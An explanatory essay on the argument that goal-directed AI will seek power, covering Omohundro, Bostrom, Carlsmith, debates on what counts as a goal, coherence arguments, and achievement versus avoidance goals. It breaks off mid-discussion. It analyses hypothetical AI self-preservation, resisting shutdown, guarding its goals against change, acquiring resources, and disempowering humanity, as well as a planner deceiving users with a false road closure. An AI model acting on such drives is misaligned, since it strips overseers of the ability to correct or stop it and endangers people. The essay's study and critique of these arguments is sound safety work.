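# Goal-directed behaviour and power-seeking in AI: reaching goal states and avoiding catastrophe

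## The argument that AI systems will seek power

The argument from power-seeking is one of the main reasons people give for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Roughly, the argument is that an AI system that has goals and plans well will do better at nearly any of those goals if it has more power, which here means the ability to achieve goals, so it has a reason to seek power. If its goals conflict with what people want, it has a reason to seek power at their expense, and a capable enough system might succeed. The system doesn't need to be conscious or to hate anyone for this to happen.

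The argument predicts how a system will behave from the mere fact that it has a goal, without specifying which. This makes the argument appealing, since nobody knows what goals future systems will have, but it is also a reason to examine it closely. The argument doesn't apply to a system with no goals, and it isn't obvious that every kind of goal leads to power-seeking in the same way.

### From "drives" to instrumental convergence

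The modern form of the argument starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to argue that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain tendencies. His argument assumed very little about these systems. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), his conference presentation of the paper, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it.

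*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. This goal leads to subgoals that nobody has to program in. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone changes its goal so that it also plays checkers, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to keep its goal as it is. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. The goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob a bank to get them.

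Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument drew on economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can spend all its money driving in circles. Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would try to remove flaws like that and would end up close to an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

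The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the underlying idea and changed the vocabulary. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His replacement, the instrumental convergence thesis, has two parts. Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals (goals it pursues for their own sake) and a wide range of situations. For that reason, these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The move from "useful" to "pursued" is a real inference, and critics have gone after it. Bostrom named five categories of things that qualify:

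- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can act for its goal later;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, because otherwise its future self will work for something else;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
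- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

He noted exceptions to the list. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent might deliberately adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its promises, so that others will trade with it. If rivals have already taken all the resources within reach, a latecomer may gain nothing by expanding.

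Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using the resources, it never has a reason to stop.

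The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't imply that an AI system's goals will be bad, so Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A system far more intelligent than any human could, in principle, care only about calculating the decimals of pi. In many situations, such a system would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself. People could be a threat to it, and their bodies are made of matter it could use.

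In this argument, AI systems seek power only as a means to other goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website that explains mathematics and AI, illustrates this with plane tickets. Passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there, not because they have an urge to buy tickets.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's thesis does not by itself predict what will happen in the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply the missing steps, in a form that lets readers say exactly which one they reject. He considers only AI systems that meet three conditions.

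The first, advanced capability, means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second, agentic planning, means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The last, strategic awareness, means that this model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

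A thermostat doesn't plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the game, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to promote an objective of its own.

Carlsmith calls systems that meet all three conditions APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His argument then has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

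1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they'd meet in use, than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
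5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith attaches a probability to each premise and so arrives at one for the whole.

A system with no goals, however capable, fails the condition of agentic planning, so showing that people can build one doesn't support premise 1. Premises 3 and 4 can't be true of it, because Carlsmith restricts both to power-seeking that happens "because of problems with their objectives", and this system has no objectives. Premises 5 and 6 then don't apply either, because there is no power-seeking to scale up. An analogue of premise 2 might still hold, since companies may badly want to build the system, but it would no longer be a step towards the catastrophe he describes. If all the advanced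 systems that people deploy had no goals, the argument would fail at premise 4.

AI systems without goals could still do a great deal of harm. Carlsmith argues that this harm would resemble a nuclear meltdown, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist cleanup. People would therefore have a chance to notice and fix the problem.

Much of the argument depends on whether advanced systems will have goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note that instrumental convergence and orthogonality both assume they will. They contrast Carlsmith's view that goal pursuit is too useful for developers to do without with the researcher Eric Drexler's view that people can, and should, build very advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith himself says it would be a substantial comfort if APS systems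 turned out not to be uniquely useful. But he also describes how a system could pursue a goal, such as making a company money, that none of its components pursues on its own. In his example, one component predicts the company's earnings under a given plan, another generates plans that score well, another checks whether human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and another splits the plan into tasks.

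On this account, having a goal, even a bad one, isn't enough to make an AI system a danger to everyone. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A during certain storms when it should supply town B too. This behaviour is misaligned because the designers didn't intend it and it comes from the system's objectives rather than incompetence. It could badly hurt people in town B. The danger to everyone else begins if the system hacks into other computers to serve town A better, or resists the engineers who come to take it off the grid.

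Carlsmith also requires much less of a goal than Omohundro did. His planners don't need to represent an objective function explicitly or maximise expected utility, and their objectives can be short-term or change with circumstances. This makes it easier for real systems to qualify, but less clear that those that do will seek power as single-mindedly as the chess robot. Carlsmith says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

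### Three things "power" can mean

The word "power" is a further problem. In a note, Carlsmith defines it as roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, and refers readers to Alexander Turner and colleagues for a formal version. Premise 5, however, is about people losing control of their own future. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that the case for AI risk tends to switch between these two different ideas. They distinguish three notions of power.

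Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions. The president of the United States has a lot of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, even if the moon were useful to some agent, because people don't depend on it.

An agent with a fixed goal has goal robust power when it is well placed to achieve that goal however events turn out. Suppose two people are travelling to the airport by bus, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She has more power in this sense, and the money matters only because it lets her change her plan if something goes wrong. Chess players similarly fight for the centre of the board long before they can see a checkmate.

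Goal agnostic power is how useful something is across many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has. Survival is very useful by this measure. Money is fairly useful, though it does little for someone who wants to be a Catholic monk. The presidency is less useful than one might expect, because it interferes with goals such as playing professional baseball or avoiding the press.

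Levinstein and Rushing think the case for instrumental convergence is good when power means robustness, because almost any agent with a distant goal in an unpredictable world does better with plans that survive surprises. But the conclusion people worry about concerns control of resources, which a robust plan doesn't require. The woman with the taxi fare has made her plan robust without taking anything that anyone else needs. She could make it more robust still by seizing the bus company, but predicting that she will do so requires the further assumption that this is her best way of catching the plane, which is false for nearly every traveller.

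To complete the argument, someone has to show that, for an AI system with a particular goal and particular abilities, the most robust plan includes taking control of things people need. Showing that such control would help isn't enough. Arbital points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but a $400 one would too, which is a good reason not to expect you to buy the expensive one. Showing that power is goal agnostic isn't enough either. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal can reasonably bet that the agent will want money, but the agent has its own goal and doesn't average over all the goals it might have had. Similarly, Bales and colleagues point out that the goals of future AI systems will come from particular training methods and human intentions, so they may not be typical of possible goals in general.

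There are several arguments for this step. Levinstein and Rushing grant that a system might take drastic measures if it saw people, or a rival AI that people might build, as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. The threat case seems the most important, because a robust plan has to withstand surprises such as people switching the system off. Bostrom argues that, with mature technology, an agent could gather resources across much of the observable universe by making one self-reproducing probe, so even a small benefit would justify doing so. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a similar idea mathematically. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a goal that is indifferent to what happens in some of them, perhaps including the one where people live. Extra resources never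 reduce what the agent can do elsewhere, so it loses nothing by exploiting a region it doesn't care about, provided it gains at least as many resources as it uses. That condition matters a good deal, since people would presumably fight back.

However, seeking control has opportunity costs. A mathematician would cross the street for $10 million but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Similarly, an AI system that depends on electricity, chips and human labour might prefer to trade with people. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that a system built to calculate pi could try to maintain a healthy, innovative economy instead of seizing chip factories. They also suggest that it might seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation, which is less reassuring because the microbes might use resources that people would miss.

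They end up agnostic, and put the chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. Others have also found the general thesis weaker than the argument needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but doubts that it predicts much without information about an agent's goals, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough for the argument. The step from robustness to control looks most plausible for a system so far ahead of everyone else that it can easily take what it wants, and much less plausible for one that has to bargain.

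### Whose goal?

If the conclusion depends on which goal an AI system has, it may also depend on the kind of goal. The agent with 32 paperclips to make has an achievement goal, which it meets by bringing about a certain state at least once. Another agent might have an avoidance goal, which it meets only if certain bad states never occur. This second agent may still have reason to seek power, although it seems safer at first because it could leave the world alone whenever nothing bad is about to happen. Arbital considers a superintelligence whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible, and concludes that it would build fortresses around the button and stockpile energy for repairs. The example leaves open whether avoidance goals in general give an AI system the same reason to seek power as achievement goals do.

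Humanity's goal, as distinct from an AI system's, can also be described as either avoiding a state or reaching one. Carlsmith estimates how likely an existential catastrophe is by 2070, which treats humanity's task as avoidance. A different estimate would be how likely humanity is to reach a state in which it is lastingly safe from AI. The answers can differ a lot, because humanity could get to 2070 without a catastrophe and still have no reliable way to control its most capable systems. Neither estimate would show what the AI systems themselves are aiming at, because a system with an avoidance goal could cause the catastrophe and systems with achievement goals could help people reach safety.

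## What counts as goal-directed behaviour

The argument from power-seeking applies only to systems with goals, so anyone who uses it needs a way to test whether a system has goals. A good test picks out the systems that have a reason to seek power. If the test also includes systems with no such reason, passing it isn't evidence of danger. And if it misses systems that would seek power anyway, a system that fails it may still be dangerous.

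Much of the debate goes back to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who argued that under the most popular test, which comes from economics, all behaviour counts as goal-directed.

### Expected-utility maximisation

On the economists' account, to have a goal is to maximise expected utility. The mathematical basis is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about agents that choose between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of A, a 20% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. Suppose an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

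- completeness: given any two lotteries, it prefers one of them or is indifferent;
- transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers.

Then there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of

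p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

Shah sees the theorem as a way of describing choices briefly. If an agent's choices among ten outcomes follow no pattern, you have to record 45 comparisons. If they are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Adding lotteries makes the number of comparisons infinite, but for an agent that meets all four conditions you need only ten numbers, one for each outcome. The theorem allows any numbers, so it does not favour functions that assign high value to money or survival over one that assigns high value to some odd sequence of movements.

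Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are whole histories of the world. For example, a device might move its arm left once a second, whatever is happening around it. If the arm could move left or right each second, there are eight possible histories over three seconds. A utility function that assigns 1 to left-left-left and 0 to the other seven gives the device the highest possible score, so the device is a perfect expected-utility maximiser. The same is true of a device that follows a list of movements somebody drew up by rolling dice, if its utility function assigns 1 to that list and 0 to all others.

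This description predicts no power-seeking. Suppose the first device has battery power for ten more movements, but could spend one second plugging itself into a socket to get power for another thousand. An agent trying to make as many left movements as possible would plug itself in, losing one movement to gain a thousand. But the function that describes the device gives 1 to any history in which the arm moves left whenever it can, and 0 to all others. Plugging itself in would score 0, while running down after ten seconds would score 1, as would being off after four seconds because an engineer pulled out the battery. The device therefore has no reason to stop the engineer. The two scoring rules look almost the same, but only the one that counts movements gives a reason to seek power, and the arm's steady movement doesn't show which rule to use.

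People care about histories as well as outcomes, so trying to fix the test by letting utility depend only on snapshots (the state of the world at a given time, regardless of how it came about) rules out too much. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Judged by her location, she has paid twice to be where she started, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted a trip to Paris. There is no obvious reason why AI systems couldn't care about histories too.

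Shah objects to inferring that a system has a goal merely because some utility function fits its behaviour. He doesn't claim that expected-utility maximisers are harmless. He expects that a system that contains an explicit utility function, and works out which action maximises it, would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to contain it explicitly.

### Two ways to play noughts and crosses

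Shah's own account concerns what a system does in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first searches every possible continuation of each legal move to the end of the game, then picks the move that does best against a good opponent. The second looks up its move in a table that has an entry for every position. If the table is correct, the programs play identically, so you couldn't tell them apart by watching ordinary games.

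Then somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program adapts to the new rules and still plays well, but the program with the table keeps making rows of three and loses to almost anyone. For Shah, to say that a system has a goal is to predict that it will do whatever best achieves the goal in situations it hasn't met before. This suits the argument from power-seeking, which also relies on predictions about new situations, such as the prediction that an AI system will resist when somebody first tries to switch it off.

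Still, the searching program has no reason to seek power. It considers only moves on the board, so it never considers stealing a faster processor. Omohundro's imaginary robot had reason to break into other computers, but real chess programs also consider only moves, and they became far better than any human without trying to shut down other software on the machine. A system with the goal of winning has a reason to seek power only if it can consider actions outside the game.

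However, a program could gain resources without considering such actions or having a goal that explains why it takes them. Suppose a chess program's search sometimes fills the computer's memory, and the operating system responds by closing other programs. The chess program then has more memory, looks further ahead and wins more often, so training reinforces whatever led it to fill the memory. Nothing in the program represents the other programs. By Shah's test, this behaviour is more like the table than the search, because the program would probably keep filling the memory even on a computer where doing so only made it crash.

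Shah admits that he can't say exactly what counts as a goal. He thinks "human well-being" should count and "choose actions whose names begin with A" shouldn't, although both can be used to predict behaviour in new situations. Searching for the best action isn't enough, because a program could search for actions that begin with A. An explicit list of goals isn't necessary either, because people pursue goals without any obvious list in their brains. Shah first said that systems that choose whichever action their overseer would most approve of weren't goal-directed. Readers objected that pleasing someone is a goal like any other, and he later stopped describing these systems that way, but he maintained that it matters whether a system takes its goals from someone else.

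One proposal is to ask when it is useful to model something as a maximiser. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes. Describing a rock this way is useless, because you have to know what the rock will do before you can write the function down. The *Comment* argues that when it is useful to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to you.

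Shah had already considered this idea and found it ambiguous. The model may be useful because it has predicted the system accurately in many situations, which is good evidence about the system. Or it may be useful only because we know too little about the system to have a better model, in which case we shouldn't put much trust in what it implies about an extreme situation, such as an opportunity to take over the world. He suspects that some people assume a superintelligent system must pursue a goal simply because they can't think how else it could do impressive things.

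### Ngo's six abilities

In 2020, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Shah about utility functions and criticised two other accounts.

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent and predict what it will do given its beliefs and desires. If the predictions are reliable, it counts as an agent. Ngo objects that this works only if we already know roughly which goals the thing is likely to have. We know this about other people, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what it does). We wanted a theory of agency to tell us whether our ideas about human goals apply to such a network.

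The intentional stance and the utility account also work poorly for agents that try and fail. A beginner at chess is trying to win, but her moves don't maximise her chances of winning, so someone who saw only the moves might infer that she had some odd goal instead. Ngo concludes that we have to look at how a system thinks as well as what it does.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had proposed a definition of this kind in their work on mesa-optimisers, optimisers that arise inside a system during training. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo calls this a promising start but wonders what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He also complains that the definition doesn't distinguish human planners from gradient descent, which trains neural networks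 through many small adjustments without planning anything.

His alternative is a list of six abilities:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it judges these plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future;
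- coherence: the whole system works towards the plan that it judges best;
- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

All of these traits come in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. Satnav software shows a little consequentialism when it sends drivers round a traffic jam. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. A system could answer very hard questions and still lack planning or consequentialism altogether.

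For power-seeking, scale seems especially important. Ngo imagines wanting to put a cup on a table and finding that he must first bring about world peace. He says he would shrug and give up. He doesn't attribute this to safe values, since the goal was only ever about a certain cup, a certain table and the usual ways of moving one to the other. Similarly, ordering ten coffees makes it slightly more likely that at least one will arrive, but someone who wants a coffee doesn't usually think of the task as maximising the probability of having one. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips does think of its task that way, which is why it never stops checking. So you can't tell from how people would phrase an agent's goal alone whether it has an open-ended reason to gather resources.

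Ngo reserves the term "goal-directed agency" for agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from means such as resources and self-preservation, and which pursue those means even when this leads to extreme outcomes. This picks out the dangerous systems very well, but partly by definition, since an agent that takes useful means to extremes will seek power when power is useful. Anyone arguing that AI will seek power then mainly has to show that people will build such agents. Ngo doesn't think they will appear automatically as systems get more intelligent. He thinks agency has to develop during training, and that a system could learn to answer questions nobody else can without acquiring any of the six abilities, although competition between companies may favour training methods that produce them.

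Ngo also grants that these six abilities don't determine whether a system will seek power. A system with all six might never seek influence because its goal is to remain subordinate to people, while a system with few of them might seek power for its own sake because training had rewarded it for gaining power. A system that judges outcomes also needs a standard to judge them by, so his objection to "explicit representation" may apply to his own list. When a reader raised this, Ngo agreed that the idea needed more work.

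### A fixed end and varying means

The searching program and the satnav both vary their means to reach a fixed end. That suggests a simpler definition, in which behaviour is goal-directed if a system chooses it for its expected effect on some outcome, and changes it when circumstances change so that the outcome still comes about. A walker heading for a spot goes round a wall in the way, whereas a ball rolling downhill towards the same spot stops at the wall. The device with the moving arm isn't goal-directed, because it would do the same thing whatever the results.

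The first half of the definition excludes some very good planners. Shah mentions Google Maps, which finds efficient routes but doesn't try to gather resources. Google Maps varies the means, but it doesn't choose its own outputs for their effects. It searches possible routes for a good one and displays it, without searching the things it could display for the one most likely to get you to your destination. A program that did that second search might display a false road closure if it predicted that you would drive better on another road.

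Critics replied that Google Maps is a poor guide to more general systems, because people give it the map. A system that built its own model of the world would learn that money and computing power are useful for most things, and might include them in the plans it suggested. If people followed those plans without understanding them, having humans carry them out would make little difference. This seems right, but the danger depends on people following such plans blindly, which they could refuse to do.

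*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a weaker definition, under which an agent is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, doesn't qualify if it simply learns from the data, but it does have a preference if it artificially gives one category twice the weight of another. A language model that has learned only to model human text doesn't qualify either, but developers usually then give it goals by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people like.

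This criterion is too broad as a test for power-seeking. The lopsided classifier has a kind of preference, but it doesn't take the possible consequences of its labels into account, so it has no use for power. A more helpful criterion is the paper's further requirement that a goal-directed system have some lasting state that tracks what it values, so that it can pursue those things.

The second half of the simpler definition links goal-directed behaviour to power. A system that finds a way round a closed road is treating the closure as an obstacle. Suppose it can also foresee that people might switch it off, as Carlsmith's strategically aware planners could, and that it could act to prevent this. Its ability to get round obstacles then gives it a reason to do so. The strength of that reason depends on the goal and how far ahead the system looks.

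### Whether coherence leads to goals

A system might also start with only weak or muddled goals and become more goal-directed over time. One reason to expect this is that inconsistency wastes resources, as it did for Omohundro's agent, which spent its money driving in circles between three cities. According to coherence arguments, which generalise from cases like this, a sufficiently advanced agent won't leave itself open to pointless losses, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in the way that worries people.

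Shah rejects the last step, since the device with the moving arm also maximises expected utility. He also considers a universe without chance, where an AI system can predict everything perfectly. Such a system should be at least as dangerous as one in our universe. But it never faces a lottery, so roughly the only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions that still matters is transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Nobody could show from transitivity alone that the system will take over the world. Shah concludes that the danger must come from which outcomes the system ranks highly, which the theorem doesn't restrict.

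Shah makes a similar point about intelligence. In principle, a system could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to change it, without the model affecting what the system did. He agrees that nobody would build this. But then the reason to expect AI systems to have goals depends on what people will build, which requires separate evidence. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

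Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but she thinks it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can think up preferences that would make sense of its behaviour.

In her main example, a bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with no usable morning classes, when a better one cost $5. If the bot has internal preferences for the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is so even though someone could say, from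 its behaviour alone, that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

It isn't obvious that preferences exist apart from behaviour in this way. Grace defends the idea with the example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happily chatting, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary for now, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

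Grace suggests three ways that pressure towards coherence could work. An agent might fix its own inconsistent preferences, its makers might fix them, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She concentrates on the first and expects the others to be similar. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on something like twelve, and is very unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. It will want much the same things as before but waste less effort getting them, like a company that stops cycling through three chief executives with opposite plans. Grace therefore guesses that becoming more coherent usually means becoming more goal-directed.

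She doesn't say how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between simple gambles. An agent with strange but consistent preferences, such as valuing red balls more on Tuesdays, has no internal pressure to change. If a system has nothing like preferences, the arguments don't obviously apply to it.

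Shah and Grace disagreed less than their titles suggest. Grace distinguished between having goals weakly, so that outcomes make some difference to what a system does, and having them strongly, so that it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She thought coherence would push systems from the weak kind towards the strong kind. Shah said this argument made sense, and that he had been disputing the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. Both thought the pressure probably disappears for systems with no goal-directedness at all. Neither claimed to know whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has slight goals or stays weak until the system is close to a perfect maximiser. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, written up after the exchange, Grace likewise held that the pressure depends on a system having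 some minimal goal-directedness to begin with.

Some of their disagreement remained. Shah thinks coherence has little to do with whether a system would take over the world. He worries about systems that consider many plans, predict their consequences, score the plans by some flawed measure and carry out the one with the highest score. A system that predicted the consequences of plans and explained them to people could be just as coherent without choosing a plan and carrying it out.

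The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026 and said that Shah's objection missed the point. Developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards some results and not others. If the rewards depend on later outcomes, training will remove strategies that go round in circles, along with any preference for going round in circles. Others replied that this supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, because the way companies train AI systems gives a reason to think that outcomes will matter to those systems. One reply gave the example of pupils in a classroom stock-market game who care only about making the share prices spell out funny numbers. Anyone who wanted to make money could easily exploit them. But someone pointed out that these pupils would soon run out of pretend money, and the ones who traded consistently would dominate the market. The training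 and market arguments both look sound to me as far as they go, but they support different claims. Competition can make the survivors coherent in pursuing whatever it rewards, without making them care about the distant future.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. Coherence arguments rely on theorems on which an agent is liable to choose strategies worse than others available to it unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists, and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's doesn't qualify. An agent with incomplete preferences, for example, could avoid such strategies. Suppose you can't decide between a holiday in Norway and one in Greece, and adding £10 to the Norwegian trip wouldn't settle it. You might swap Norway plus £10 for Greece, and then Greece for Norway alone, leaving you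 £10 worse off. But you can keep your incomplete preferences and avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option you have already turned down.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, but notes that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power. An agent that can take any of ten actions at each of twenty steps would have to compare 10²⁰ sequences and update all its beliefs perfectly after every observation, so real systems have to take shortcuts. The paper suggests that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from how it was trained would be an important advance.

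*Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Bales 2023, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) also concludes that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility. A summary from the Global Priorities Institute uses continuity as its example. Suppose an agent prefers a pound to nothing, and nothing to a nuclear meltdown. If its preferences are continuous, it would accept some tiny probability of a meltdown for the sake of a pound. An agent that refused at any probability would violate continuity, so no ordinary utility function would describe it. But it could still rank its options consistently, by the chance of a meltdown first and by money second, so it would never pay for a series of trades that left it where it started. This agent fails the economists' test of acting as if it maximised expected utility, yet it might plan carefully, adapt to every setback and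 go to great lengths to make a meltdown slightly less likely.

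## Goals of reaching a state and goals of avoiding one

A robot that fetches coffee has an achievement goal, because it succeeds only once there is coffee on the right desk. An agent that cares above all about preventing a nuclear meltdown has an avoidance goal, and it doesn't have to get anything done as long as the meltdown never happens. Some of the apparent difference between the two kinds of goal comes only from phrasing, so it helps to define them exactly.

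### Eventually and always

*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the example of a delivery robot called Rob. Rob is in one of four places. It may or may not have coffee, and it may or may not have mail. Sam, who has an office in one of the four places, may or may not want coffee, and there may or may not be mail waiting for him. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. Poole and Mackworth define goals as conditions on the states that an agent passes through:

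- an achievement goal must hold in the final state;
- a maintenance goal must hold in every state along the way;
- a transient goal must hold at some point along the way.

Having coffee is a transient goal for Rob, which has to pick up the coffee to deliver it and doesn't have it afterwards. Many writers use "achievement goal" more loosely, for what Poole and Mackworth call a transient goal. The difference matters when something can undo the result. If a robot delivers a coffee and then knocks it over, it has met an achievement goal in the loose sense but not in the strict one. The loose sense is more useful here because reaching a state in that sense is the exact opposite of avoiding it.

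In *Goals in Agent Systems* (2008), van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff classify the goals that programmers give to software agents. They separate goals about actions, such as carrying out a plan, from goals about states of affairs. Goals about states can concern a single state, as in achieving something, or many states, as in maintaining something. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, they write an achievement goal as ◇φ (φ is eventually true) and a maintenance goal as □φ (φ is always true).

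Suppose the world passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If G is the set of target states and B is the set of bad states, the two goals are:

- achievement: sₜ is in G for at least one time t;
- avoidance: sₜ is not in B for any time t.

Leuştean (2024), in *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, gives equivalent definitions and describes each task as a game against the environment. In the achievement game, the agent wins if it can force the environment into a state in G. In the avoidance game, the environment is an opponent trying to force the agent into a state in B, and the agent needs a strategy that keeps it out whatever the environment does.

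An agent trying to reach a state fails exactly when an opponent trying to prevent that state succeeds, as with a striker and a goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out. But you can't turn an achievement goal into an avoidance goal for the same agent just by naming the opposite state. If Rob starts in the laboratory, it can still reach Sam's office, but it has already failed at never being outside Sam's office. This does work for maintenance goals. The computer scientist Ian Horswill points out that avoiding something is the same as maintaining its opposite, so "don't die" and "stay alive" are the same goal.

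*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) treats achievement and maintenance as a single kind of goal that varies in how long the state has to last. This view has some merit, since some goals fall in between, such as maintaining φ until ψ becomes true. But the two also differ in where the agent starts, which is usually outside a state it has to achieve and inside a state it has to maintain.

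### When only the wording changes

You could tell a robot to get Sam a coffee, or to avoid a future in which Sam never gets one. An expected-utility maximiser would treat the two instructions the same, even though the second sounds more cautious.

To see why, give a history of the world utility 1 if it reaches G and 0 if it doesn't. An option that reaches G with probability p then has expected utility

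p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Now give histories that reach G utility 0 and all others −1. The same option has expected utility

p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1.

Every option's score has fallen by 1, so the options stay in the same order. Their order is also the same under an avoidance goal whether you reward the agent for a history with no meltdown or penalise it for a history with one.

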